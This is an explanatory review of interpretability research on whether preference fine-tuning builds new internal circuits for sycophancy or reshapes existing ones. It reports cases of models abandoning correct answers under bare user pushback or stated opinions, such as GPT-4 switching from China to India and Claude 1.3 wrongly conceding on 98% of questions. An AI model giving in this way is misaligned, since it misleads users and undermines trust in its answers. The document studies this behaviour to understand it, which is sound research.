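# Whether preference fine-tuning gives language models new internal structure for giving in to users

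## Giving in to users, the stages of training, and the tools for looking inside a model

In research on language models, sycophancy means a model's tendency to side with its user even when this makes its answers less accurate. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from GPT-4. A user asked which country had produced the most rice in 2020, and the model correctly named China. The user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", without offering a figure or an argument or suggesting another country. The model then apologised, cited United Nations food statistics and named India.

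Such reversals are common. Sharma and colleagues put the same objection to five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of the questions. Chat models begin as text predictors and go through several more stages of training before release, including one that favours the replies people prefer. Researchers have usually blamed that stage for the behaviour. It is less clear whether it builds new mechanisms for giving in or strengthens and redirects mechanisms the model had already acquired from text.

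### Kinds of giving in

The rice exchange is an example of capitulation, in which the model drops an answer it has already given because the user objects. Deference happens before the model has answered, when the prompt contains a claim, such as "I think the answer is B" or a professor's verdict, and the model shifts towards it. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measures deference and capitulation separately and reports that they arise at different points in training.

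Objections also differ in the information they give the model. A stated opinion names the answer that the user favours, so a model that gives in can adopt that answer. The user can state the opinion before the model answers, which invites deference, or afterwards, which invites capitulation. Bare pushback gives neither a reason nor an alternative, so a model that gives in must find a replacement answer itself, as GPT-4 did with India.

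Flattery, such as inflated praise for a poem, is different because there is no correct answer for the model to abandon. Sharma and colleagues found that assistants judged a poem or an argument more favourably when the user claimed to have written it or to like it. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, distinguish such praise from sycophantic agreement, in which a model abandons an otherwise correct answer, and study only the latter.

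A model that was wrong should yield to a user who is right, so experimenters tend to start from questions that the model answers correctly on its own. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, used 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of school and university subjects, that every model in their study got right in the first turn. They then tried 11 challenges of varying force, including "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". Every change to a wrong answer in such a test replaces a correct one, but the rate of these changes doesn't show how the same model treats a user with a valid correction.

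### From pretraining to a finished chat model

A developer first trains a network to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. The Allen Institute for AI pretrained the 7-billion-parameter version of its open model Olmo 3 on 6 trillion tokens, trained it on 100 billion more from a second mix of data, and then extended the amount of text it can take in at once to 65,000 tokens (*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, 2026). A base model can continue a dialogue, but only because it was trained to continue text. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, treat the gap between that objective and following a user's instructions as the problem that later training has to solve.

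Post-training is all the training done after this point. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where the model learns from example replies. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method became the standard, Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors and trained on about 13,000 prompts. If the example replies readily give in to users, a model can learn to do the same at this stage, before any training on comparisons between replies.

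Preference optimisation uses comparisons in place of examples. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank several replies to the same prompt, and the developer trains a reward model to predict their choices. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the usual form. The reward model gives each reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, and the probability that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

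$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance of winning the comparison. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model $\pi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The second term is a penalty that measures how far the model's probabilities over replies have drifted from those of a reference model, normally the SFT model, and $\beta$ sets its weight. The penalty applies to outputs, so it doesn't directly limit how the components inside the model may change to produce them.

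Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model or a reinforcement-learning loop. Each training example consists of a prompt, a preferred reply $y_w$ and a rejected reply $y_l$, and the developer minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

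The loss falls when the preferred reply becomes more probable relative to the rejected one, measured against the reference model. Pairs that the model still ranks wrongly have the most weight in the update. The model is therefore trained on the difference between two replies rather than to copy the better one.

Many recipes end with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether, for example, a mathematical answer is correct, so the reward does not depend on anyone's approval. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes this sequence of SFT, DPO and verifiable rewards, taken from the earlier Tülu 3 recipe. *Olmo 3* (2025) keeps the order for its Instruct model and also includes variants that apply reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without SFT or DPO. Developers of such open models publish a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, after each stage.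 People often use "RLHF" loosely to mean all of post-training, which causes some of the disagreement about where sycophancy comes from.

### How RLHF came to take the blame

People rate replies that agree with them more highly, so a model trained on their ratings learns to agree. Evidence from Sharma and colleagues made this the standard account. They took 15,000 pairs of replies from hh-rlhf, an Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful reply, and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and fit with the user's views. They then used logistic regression to predict the human choice from these features. With the other features held equal, no single feature changed a reply's probability of being chosen by more than about 6%, but agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive.

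However, in the same paper, the authors found that the data also rewarded truthfulness and that Claude 2 was already sycophantic at the start of its reinforcement learning. They concluded that pretraining and SFT probably contribute to sycophancy too.

A larger re-test suggests that the tilt toward agreeable replies in preference data is modest. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) graded replies in three preference datasets, then took the share of pairs in which the preferred reply was more agreeable and subtracted the share in which it was less agreeable. The difference was 10.6 points in hh-rlhf, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which draws on annotators from five countries. It was often largest where agreeing with the user was appropriate. In hh-rlhf, it was 14.5 points for valid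 factual claims but only 3.4 for invalid moral or interpersonal claims. Chatbot Arena was an exception, with a difference of 23.4 points for invalid moral or interpersonal claims. Even if the tilt is weak, a model may still learn a general link between agreement and reward from examples in which the user happened to be right.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) defend a version of the standard account in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, but describe the earlier evidence as mostly observational. That evidence does not separate the effect of the learned reward from that of the optimisation algorithm. A study of preference data, however large, also cannot show which parts of a network changed.

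### Looking inside the model

All the standard tools can be applied to an example from the experiments of Chen and colleagues. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, is given a science question with four lettered choices, of which (D), helium, is correct. In the plain run, the prompt contains only the question and the choices, and the model answers D. In the deceptive run, the user adds "I believe the answer is (B)", which is hydrogen, and the model answers B. Both prompts end with the opening words of a reply, cut off just before the letter, so the next token is the answer. This example shows deference, but the tools work the same way on a second turn.

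At every token position, the model keeps a vector of 4,096 numbers called the residual stream. Each of the 32 layers reads these vectors and adds its output to them. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at the final position into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the logits determine the probabilities. The difference between two logits is the log-odds of one token against the other. If the logit for D (helium) is 3 higher than the logit for B (hydrogen), the model gives D about 20 times the probability of B.

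Yao and colleagues use this lead, measured before any suggestion, to gauge how firmly the model holds its answer. A suggestion's push is the amount by which it reduces the lead. If the lead is 3, a push of 2 leaves helium ahead, while a push of 4 changes the answer to hydrogen. The same push can therefore change one model's answer but not another's, so a count of changed answers doesn't separate the user's influence from the model's firmness.

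The final logits show which answer wins and by how much, but not how the model arrived at it. Researchers can find where in the network B overtakes D with the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to the residual stream at earlier layers. Chen and colleagues point out that the logit lens misses information that the output matrix can't read, such as a trace of the user's preference for B that no later layer has yet turned into an answer.

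The model has 32 attention heads in each layer, which move information between positions. A head at the final position assigns weights to the earlier positions and copies a transformed version of their contents into the final position's residual stream. In the deceptive run, one head might copy from the letter in the user's sentence and another from the text of a choice. The weights show which positions a head copies from, but not whether the copied material affects the answer, since later layers may not use it.

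A property of a text often corresponds to a direction, a vector in the space of activations along which the property varies. (Activations are the numbers the network computes on a given input, including the residual stream.) To find a direction for the user's opinion, a researcher can average the residual stream over many deceptive runs and subtract its average over the plain runs. But the extra sentence in the deceptive prompts also changes their length and other properties, so the resulting direction may represent one of those differences rather than agreement.

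Cosine similarity measures how nearly two directions $u$ and $v$ coincide:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

The cosine of two directions is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. A researcher can extract an opinion direction from the base model and another from the chat model and compare them, because the chat model started from the base model's weights and largely keeps its coordinates. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, but real activations are concentrated in part of the space, which can raise the cosine between directions for unrelated properties. A cosine near 1 also doesn't show whether both models use the encoded information when they answer.

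A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, trained on a model's activations. Here it might learn to predict, from the residual stream before the answer, whether the model will go along with hydrogen or keep to helium. Probes are commonly scored by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a randomly drawn case of giving in scores higher than a randomly drawn case of holding firm, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation. Because AUROC depends only on how the cases are ranked, a probe can score well and still need a new threshold on new questions. A successful probe shows that the information is present in a readable form, but the model may never use it. Chen and colleagues compared their probes with a baseline from shuffled labels, which guards against patterns found in noise but doesn't test whether the model uses the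 information.

To learn what an activation causes, one has to change it. In activation patching the researcher runs the model on the deceptive prompt and replaces one activation, such as a single head's output at the final position, with its value from the plain run. If the answer moves back towards helium, that output helped to produce the error. Chen and colleagues score the movement as

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{deceptive}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}} - \Delta_{\text{deceptive}}},$$

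where $\Delta$ is the lead of D over B in logits. Suppose helium leads by 3 in the plain run and trails by 1 in the deceptive run. A patch that lifts it to a lead of 1 has undone half the damage, and scores 0.5.

Patching also has a limitation: it can't distinguish a head that carries the user's opinion from one that only writes out whichever answer the model has reached, because patching either will restore helium. To tell them apart, Chen and colleagues add a run with no opinion, in which the labels of helium and hydrogen are swapped so that the correct letter is B. A head that writes answers also matters in this run, but a head that carries only opinions should not.

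In ablation, the researcher sets a head's output to zero or to its average, or removes a direction by subtracting the part of each activation that lies along it. If the model now answers helium despite the user's remark, the remark's influence depended on that component. The plain run serves as the control, because an ablation that makes the answers worse there has damaged the model's general ability to answer. An ablation that changes nothing is weaker evidence, because other heads may take over the removed head's function. Patching and ablation also describe only one checkpoint at a time, so using them on a finished chat model alone cannot show whether a head acquired its role in pretraining or at a later stage.

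### The question, and the comparison that cannot answer it

The question is about the difference between an SFT model and the model that preference optimisation produces from it. If the later model abandons more correct answers under the same objection, the extra capitulation may come from heads and directions that the SFT model already had, in which case preference optimisation reshaped them by strengthening, redirecting or reconnecting them. It may instead depend on a computation that the SFT model did not contain, and showing this requires a test for what counts as new. The question needs to be answered separately for cases where the user states an opinion and cases where the user objects without giving a reason.

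Most studies set a base model beside a finished chat model instead. For any measured quantity, whether a rate of capitulation or the effect of patching a head, the difference between the two is a sum:

$$\text{chat} - \text{base} = (\text{SFT} - \text{base}) + (\text{preference} - \text{SFT}) + (\text{chat} - \text{preference}).$$

A total rise of 30 points could mean that SFT added nothing and preference optimisation added 30, or that SFT added 40 and preference optimisation took away 10. Published recipes show changes in both directions. Blank and colleagues found that, at the DPO stage, capitulation rose from 12% to 32% in OLMo-3-7B but fell slightly in the official Tülu-3-8B checkpoints.

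Base models are also hard to compare with later stages because they have had no post-training on the template that separates the user's turns from the assistant's. A base model's low rate of capitulation may therefore reflect a failure to take part in the conversation at all. Yao and colleagues counted second-turn replies only where the model still answered with a letter, and excluded the OLMo-2 base model because it stopped doing so. Their study covers every stage from base to release for OLMo-2 and Tülu-3, but only the base and released versions of the official Llama-3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models.

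Even a clean comparison of the checkpoints before and after preference optimisation cannot separate the effect of the new data from that of the training objective. Blank and colleagues separated the two by fine-tuning the OLMo-3 SFT model on the preferred replies alone. Capitulation rose by less than half as much as under DPO.

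## What would count as new internal structure

Post-training changes a network's weights but not its architecture. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has the same layers and heads as its base model, so a head can be new only in what it does. New structure would be a quantity that the later checkpoint computes from its input and the earlier one did not. The later checkpoint may instead use quantities that the earlier one already had differently, which can happen in several ways. The same distinctions apply to any two successive checkpoints, such as base and SFT or SFT and DPO.

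### Five kinds of change

A head in the base model might copy the user's opinion into the residual stream at the final position. Training can amplify this mechanism by making the head write a longer vector in the same direction, or by making a later component respond more steeply to that vector. Chen and colleagues report a difference that fits this description in Llama-3.1-8B, where the ten strongest early heads have an average effect of 0.116 in the chat model and 0.051 in the base model.

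In redirection, the same input still triggers the same head, but the head writes a different vector. For example, a head that used to pass on the fact that the user mentioned hydrogen could start writing a vector that later layers treat as support for hydrogen.

Training can also give an existing signal a new use by making another component respond to it. A signal in the residual stream has no effect unless a later attention head or multilayer perceptron (MLP), the other main component of each layer, has input weights that respond to it.

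A context switch makes a mechanism run only under a certain condition, such as the presence of a user's turn. A base model might follow an opinion in a plain-text quiz but ignore the same opinion inside a chat template. Post-training could then make the template's markers activate attention heads that previously were active only in plain text.

The remaining possibility is that fine-tuning adds a computation the base model lacked. The base model might represent both the user's opinion and its own preferred answer without comparing them. A component that detects a mismatch between the two, and in response reduces the margin by which the model favors its own answer, would perform a new computation on information the base model already represented.

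Amplification, redirection, new readers and context switches all count as reshaping, though new readers are the hardest to classify. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) defines a circuit in the usual way, as a subgraph of the network that suffices to produce a behaviour, with components as nodes and causal dependencies between them as edges. Two circuits can share every node and differ in one edge, so whether a researcher reports a new circuit after fine-tuning can depend on whether they compare only the nodes or the edges too.

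Every later component already has some weight, however small, on every earlier signal, so the architecture doesn't show whether fine-tuning added a connection or strengthened an existing one. If a weight grows from 0.01 to 2, one researcher could call the change a two-hundredfold amplification and another could call it a new connection. They disagree only about words if they agree on which signal existed before fine-tuning and which components respond to it now.

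There is also no sharp boundary between new readers and new computations. If a component starts to respond to two old signals and only adds their effects, rescaling and summing those signals could produce the same result. But if its output depends on whether the two signals match, it computes a quantity that neither of them carried. A context switch is somewhat like this second case, since it makes the effect of an opinion depend on the format of the prompt. It counts as reshaping only if the mechanism already worked in some other context.

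### One flipped answer with five possible causes

A toy version of the helium question shows how little a changed answer reveals. Suppose that helium leads hydrogen by 2 logits when the prompt contains no opinion. One head carries the user's opinion as a number $s$, which is 1 if the user favours hydrogen, −1 if the user favours helium and 0 if the user has expressed no view. Later layers multiply this number by a gain $g$, so that

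$$\text{lead of helium} = 2 - g\,s.$$

With a gain of 1, a user who favours hydrogen cuts the lead to 1. The model still answers helium, with a probability of 73% if these are the only two possible answers. With a gain of 3, the lead becomes −1, the probability of helium falls to 27% and the model answers hydrogen. The head writes exactly what it wrote before, and no component has taken on a new role.

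Redirecting the head's output can produce the same flip. Suppose the later layers already had a gain of 3, but only for signals along one direction, and only a third of the head's output lay along it, so the push was 1. If training rotates the output onto that direction without changing its length, the push becomes 3.

In the version with a new reader, the original route keeps its push of 1. A second component, which already lowered the lead whenever a text contained a correction, starts responding to the opinion signal with a gain of 2, for a total push of 3. In the version with a context switch, the push was already 3 in plain text but only 1 inside the chat template, and post-training removes the difference.

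Now suppose training creates a new computation while the original route still contributes 1. A new component compares the user's opinion with the model's leading answer and, when they disagree, reduces the lead by a further 2 logits. The lead is again −1.

A prompt in which the user favours helium separates some of these cases. The amplified model then has a lead of 5, because the opinion now adds 3 logits to the original 2. The model with the mismatch detector has a lead of only 3, because the detector does not activate when the two sides agree. In real networks, though, an amplified signal that saturates at high leads could produce much the same results as a detector.

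Training can also flip the answer by making the model less firm. If it cuts the initial lead from 2 logits to 0.5 and leaves the gain at 1, hydrogen ends up half a logit ahead, even though the model processes opinions exactly as before.

### What each test would show

Most of the tests are also used on a single checkpoint, but having two checkpoints lets researchers do transplants as well. In an activation transplant, they run both checkpoints on the same prompt and insert an activation from one into the other. In a weight transplant, they copy the weights of a head or layer from one checkpoint to the other. Both kinds of transplant, like cosine comparisons, rely on the checkpoints' shared coordinates.

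The table gives the result that each change would produce in a clean case, for a head that carries the user's opinion.

| Change | Behaviour | Probe on the base model | Cosine between base and tuned directions | Head-by-head patching | Transplant between checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | A larger push from the same opinion | Finds the opinion | Near 1 | Same heads, larger effects in logits | The stronger part, whether head or reader, raises the push in the base model |
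| Redirection | A larger push, or a push towards another answer | Finds the opinion | Low at the head's output | Same head, changed effect | The tuned head's output raises the push in the base model |
| New reader | A larger push | Finds the opinion | Near 1 | Same opinion head, plus a later component with no earlier effect | The base model's direction has more effect in the tuned model than in the base model |
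| Context switch | A change in one format only | Finds the opinion in plain text, but perhaps not in chat | Near 1 where the mechanism runs in both models | Same heads, but only in some formats | Tuned activations at the template's markers turn the mechanism on |
| New computation | Dependence on a distinction that the base model ignored | Does not find the new quantity | No matching base direction | A component without an earlier counterpart | Only tuned activations supply the missing quantity |

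Several rows match in most columns. Amplification and a new reader both give a larger push, a successful probe and a cosine near 1, so telling them apart requires finding which later components respond to the signal. A low cosine can mean that the head now writes its signal in a different direction, that the signal is new, or that the base model was never in a state where the signal appeared.

The probe's result can be misleading whether it succeeds or fails. It may detect a trace of the mismatch between two answers even though the model doesn't use that trace and the computation that matters came later. It may also fail because the base model holds the information in a form that a linear probe can't extract. A failure inside a chat template is even weaker evidence if the base model can't answer questions in that format.

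Head-by-head patching measures a head together with everything downstream of it. In the toy example with the higher gain, removing the opinion restores 1 logit in the base model and 3 in the tuned model, so the head looks three times as strong although its own weights haven't changed. If the score is the share of total damage undone, even this difference disappears, because the patch undoes all the damage in both models and scores 1 in each. Patching also works best when a few components produce most of the effect. Naseem (2026) notes in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* that automated circuit searches need a tuned threshold and may miss distributed circuits.

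Transplanting parts of the tuned model into the base model helps with some of these ambiguities. If the later layers have gained strength, moving the tuned head's output doesn't change the base model's answer, but copying the later layers' weights flips it. If training has redirected the head, its output alone is enough to flip the answer. A transplant that changes nothing rules out only the part that the researcher moved.

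Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, ran into this limit. They studied models that abandon a correct answer because of a misleading cue in the prompt, such as a stated opinion. In the heads most responsible, they replaced the finished model's query and output weights with the base model's. Query weights help determine where a head attends, and output weights determine what it writes. The finished model gave in about as often as before. Copying weights could change behaviour in this set-up, because the base model gave in more often once it had the SFT model's early layers. However, a copied head still takes its input from the receiving model's other layers. Post-training may therefore still have changed the signals reaching these heads, or how later layers respond to their output.

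The same study found a large effect from an activation transplant, though between two later checkpoints. Gupta and colleagues compared the DPO versions of Tülu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B with the versions after the final reinforcement learning stage. Swapping the attention patterns in six middle layers, just below the heads that attend to the suggested letter, moved each checkpoint 61% to 73% of the way to the other's sensitivity to a suggested answer. In Tülu, some random sets of six layers did about as well, and these sets included layer 17, which holds the main head that writes the answer. New random sets that avoided this layer, the middle layers and the layers with letter-reading heads all moved the sensitivity by less than 30%. A transplant can therefore identify one place where a change takes effect even when a transplant elsewhere would work about as well.

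A convincing case that fine-tuning created a new computation needs three results. A probe would have to fail on the base model in every format in which that model can answer the questions. Removing the suspected component from the tuned model would have to restore the correct answer, and no rescaling of the base model's existing signals should reproduce the component's effect. A claim of reuse also needs an experiment showing that the old signal or component drives the new behaviour, since a high cosine similarity or a shared list of attention heads is not enough.

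### Shared circuits that grow, and vectors that stay in place

Much of the support for the view that fine-tuning mostly strengthens existing mechanisms comes from a study of a simpler skill than giving in to users. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) gave models a list of seven boxes and their contents and asked what one of the boxes contained. They compared Llama-7B with three versions fine-tuned without preference optimisation, one on user conversations and two on arithmetic.

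In Llama-7B, a circuit of 72 heads locates the right box in the list, passes on its position and fetches the object there. With the output of every other head replaced by its average, the model kept its full accuracy of 66%. The same 72 heads preserved 97% of the conversation-trained model's accuracy, and 89% and 88% of the accuracy of the two arithmetic-trained models. Random circuits of the same size scored close to zero.

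Those percentages overstate the continuity. The arithmetic-trained models were 82% accurate, and the shared heads alone reached 72% or 73%, so these heads account for only 6 or 7 of the 16 points gained over the base model. When Prakash and colleagues searched the arithmetic-trained models from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that roughly contained the original 72 heads. By their tests, the additional heads did the same jobs as the original ones.

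They then took the output of the object-fetching heads in a tuned model and transplanted it into Llama-7B, which raised Llama-7B's accuracy to the tuned model's. Under the five-way classification, this counts as amplification plus many new connections. Whether the larger circuit is the same circuit depends on whether we compare their components or their methods. The study also kept every MLP in place, so its head counts don't measure changes in the MLPs.

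Later work has found the same mixture in a newer model. *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Foundation-Sec, which has the same architecture but has had cybersecurity training. Both models classified commands in PowerShell, a Windows scripting language, using an early detector and a late layer that integrated the evidence. Fine-tuning changed which late heads dominated, concentrated the effect in fewer of them, and added a contribution from the MLPs that depended on the meaning of particular terms. Comparing only the early detectors would have missed most of these changes.

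In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) applied DPO directly to GPT-2 medium, a base model, to make it less toxic, so SFT played no part in the change. They first trained a probe to recognise toxic comments and used it to find vectors in the MLPs that promote insults and obscenities when active. They then ran DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations, which lowered the toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 on prompts chosen to provoke toxic text.

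The toxic vectors remained after fine-tuning. According to Lee and colleagues, every parameter had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier value. Small changes across many layers added up to an offset that moved the residual stream away from the regions that activate the toxic vectors. Multiplying the input weights of just seven of these vectors by ten brought the toxicity score back to 0.458. Very small weight changes had therefore produced a large change in behaviour, so the distance between two sets of weights is a poor measure of how much structure is new.

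The follow-up study *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) tested whether DPO works mainly through the toxic vectors. In several pretrained models, it set the activations of 256 toxic neurons to their values after DPO and left the rest of the network alone. This reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of the fall in toxicity, depending on the model. The seven vectors can restore toxic output, but most of DPO's effect came from other components. Similarly, in work on sycophancy, removing a head may stop a model from giving in even if preference optimisation did not change that head.

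### Directions that carry over and directions that do not

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared several properties across base, SFT and chat versions of the same models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the direction that separates true from false statements had a high cosine similarity across all three versions. A probe trained on the base model classified statements about cities correctly 95.9% of the time from the chat model's activations, slightly better than the chat model's own probe at 94.7%. The researchers also added the direction to the models' activations to turn a "true" verdict into a "false" one or the reverse. In both the SFT and chat models, the base model's direction worked about as well as the model's own, with differences of at most 0.04 on a scale where 1 is a complete flip. This is evidence that the tuned models respond to the base model's direction.

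For refusal, by contrast, the base model's direction, taken from the difference between harmful and harmless requests, had a very low cosine similarity with the directions in both later models. When the researchers added the chat model's own direction to harmless requests, the chat model refused all of them, but it refused only 8% when they added the base model's direction.

That looks like something new, but in the SFT model the base model's direction produced refusals on 85% of harmless requests, despite the low cosine. The SFT model came from the Tülu 3 project, and Meta trained the chat model separately from the same base, so comparing them can't show that the direction lost its effect in the stages after SFT. Du and colleagues also report that refusal directions transfer from post-trained models back to base models. A base model that responds to the new direction must already have components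 that can turn it into a refusal. This makes redirection, or a new link between harmful requests and an existing refusal mechanism, more plausible than an entirely new refusal mechanism.

Du and colleagues tested how models store factual knowledge in two ways and got different results. Patching showed that the base and chat models store facts at nearly the same layers and token positions, with correlations of at least 0.98 across seven datasets. That result alone would have suggested that nothing had changed. But transplanting activations from the base model into post-trained models almost always worked, while the reverse often failed. They conclude that the old representations still function after post-training and that new ones have developed beside them.

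The clearest example of an old signal with a new use comes from models trained to reason at length. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) studied backtracking, where a model breaks off a line of reasoning with a word such as "Wait" and tries another. Ward, Lin and colleagues ran reasoning texts through Llama-3.1-8B and a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 into the same architecture. In each model, they took the average activation at layer 10 shortly before a backtracking step and subtracted the average over all text. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74.

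Ward and colleagues found that adding the base model's direction to the reasoning model made it backtrack about as much as adding the reasoning model's own direction. Neither direction made the base model backtrack at any strength they tried. The base model therefore contains a signal that causes backtracking only after training, as we would expect if training added a new mechanism that reads the signal. Ward and colleagues describe this as reuse of old representations "to form new behavioral circuits", so they treat one finding as both reuse and new structure.

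However, their evidence doesn't identify the new component that reads the direction, and the behaviour might depend on a new computation further downstream. The direction was also active in much text where no backtracking followed, and the model sometimes backtracked without it, so it can be only part of the mechanism. Random noise also made the reasoning model write "Wait" more often, though the extracted direction had a clearly larger effect.

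### When a feature only looks new

Researchers can also search for new structure without choosing a behaviour first. One way is to train a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that learns to reconstruct the activations of two models from a shared dictionary of features, using only a few features at a time. Each feature has one vector for the base model and one for the chat model. If the base vector is close to zero, researchers label the feature "chat-only". An early study from 2024 suggested that such features were concepts introduced by fine-tuning.

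*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that many of these labels were mistakes. The original training objective penalized the length of each vector. If a feature was present but weak in the base model, removing its base vector could lower the total loss. The loss was also the same whether a concept found in both models was represented once, by a shared feature, or twice, by a separate feature for each model. A concept present in both models could therefore appear as a chat-only feature.

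To detect such errors, Minder and colleagues took each supposedly chat-only feature and found the multiple of its chat vector that best explained the base model's activations, then divided it by the corresponding multiple for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. In Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, most of the 3,176 features the original method had labelled chat-only failed this check. Most of the chat-only features found with a different objective passed. This objective, called BatchTopK, keeps only the most active features across a batch of texts and does not directly penalize vector length.

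The label also depends on a threshold. When the chat vector is the longer of the two, the score for how specific a feature is to the chat model reduces to

$$\Delta = 1 - \frac{\|d_{\text{base}}\|}{2\,\|d_{\text{chat}}\|},$$

and features above 0.9 count as chat-only. The base vector can then have up to a fifth of the chat vector's length. A feature that fine-tuning had merely amplified sixfold would count as chat-only even without any error in training, while the threefold increase of the toy example would score 0.83 and fall outside both the chat-only range and the shared range of 0.4 to 0.6.

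One of the better-supported chat-only features activates when the user states something false, and a model could use it to resist a mistaken user. Chat training may not have created this feature, however. Minder and colleagues caution that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that now activates on different inputs.

Later work has kept the BatchTopK method but shown that it can miss real changes, whereas the original crosscoder reported new features that were not new. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) used BatchTopK to compare models from different developers and added a variant with dedicated features. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) tested BatchTopK on ten models whose developers had fine-tuned them on narrow tasks to produce known changes. BatchTopK crosscoders found a feature tied to the change in only five of the ten models at one setting and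 four at another. The paper's new method, which reserves part of the dictionary for differences, found one in all ten. If a BatchTopK crosscoder finds no new features, that is therefore only weak evidence that fine-tuning reused existing structure.

A large part of what looks new in a chat model may be a response to its chat template. In the Gemma comparison, 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on the template's markers. Minder and colleagues also fed the chat model's remaining layers a hybrid that used the chat model's activations at those markers and the base model's everywhere else. The resulting output was at least as close to the chat model's as the output from a hybrid that added the more chat-specific half of the features at every position.

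Gupta and colleagues found evidence of such a switch for deference. In plain text, most of the base models they tested often followed misleading cues. Inside a chat template, most of them rarely answered correctly, so they had few correct answers to abandon. They then fine-tuned the Llama-3.1-8B base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples with no misleading cues. In chat format, the fine-tuned model gave in at least as often as the full Tülu 3 SFT model, which was trained on 939,000 examples. Patching eight attention heads identified in Meta's chat model undid 54% to 73% of these errors, while patching random heads undid at most 3%.

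So little unrelated training is unlikely to have given those heads their role in following cues, and a context switch explains the result better. Part of the rise may still come from the models holding their answers less firmly, since the briefly tuned models answered only 48% to 54% of the questions correctly without any cue, compared with 73% for the full SFT model.

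## Which behaviour appears at which stage of training

Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Four are base models: OLMo-2, Llama-3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. The other nine were trained from these four, with Tülu-3 starting from the Llama-3.1 base model. Only OLMo-2 and Tülu-3 have SFT and DPO checkpoints, so any stage of post-training could be responsible for differences between the other chat models and their base models.

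Each checkpoint answered questions from four multiple-choice datasets, first without a suggestion and then with one added sentence naming an option. The researchers wrote 40 of these sentences, varying who made the claim, how reliable that person was and how forcefully they spoke. Some came from the user ("I think the answer is B"), others from a professor, a stranger or a note found on a desk. In a separate test, the user replied to the model's answer with a claim or a bare objection. The results on giving in cover only questions that the checkpoint answered correctly without a suggestion.

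### Why a firmer model can be pushed harder and flip less

Let $\hat a$ be the model's own answer to the plain question, and $x$ the option that an added sentence $s$ names. Firmness is then

$$\text{gap}_0 = \log p_0(\hat a) - \log p_0(x).$$

With the sentence in the prompt the lead becomes

$$\text{gap}(s) = \log p(\hat a \mid s) - \log p(x \mid s),$$

and the push is the difference:

$$\text{push} = \text{gap}_0 - \text{gap}(s).$$

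Suppose a base model answers five questions correctly, with leads of 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 4 logits over the wrong option that the user will suggest. If the user's opinion reduces each lead by 2.5 logits, the three answers with the smallest leads flip. Suppose post-training then raises the leads to 2, 4, 8, 10 and 12 logits and doubles the reduction to 5. Only two answers now flip, so the flip rate falls from 60% to 40% even though the user's opinion moves the model twice as far.

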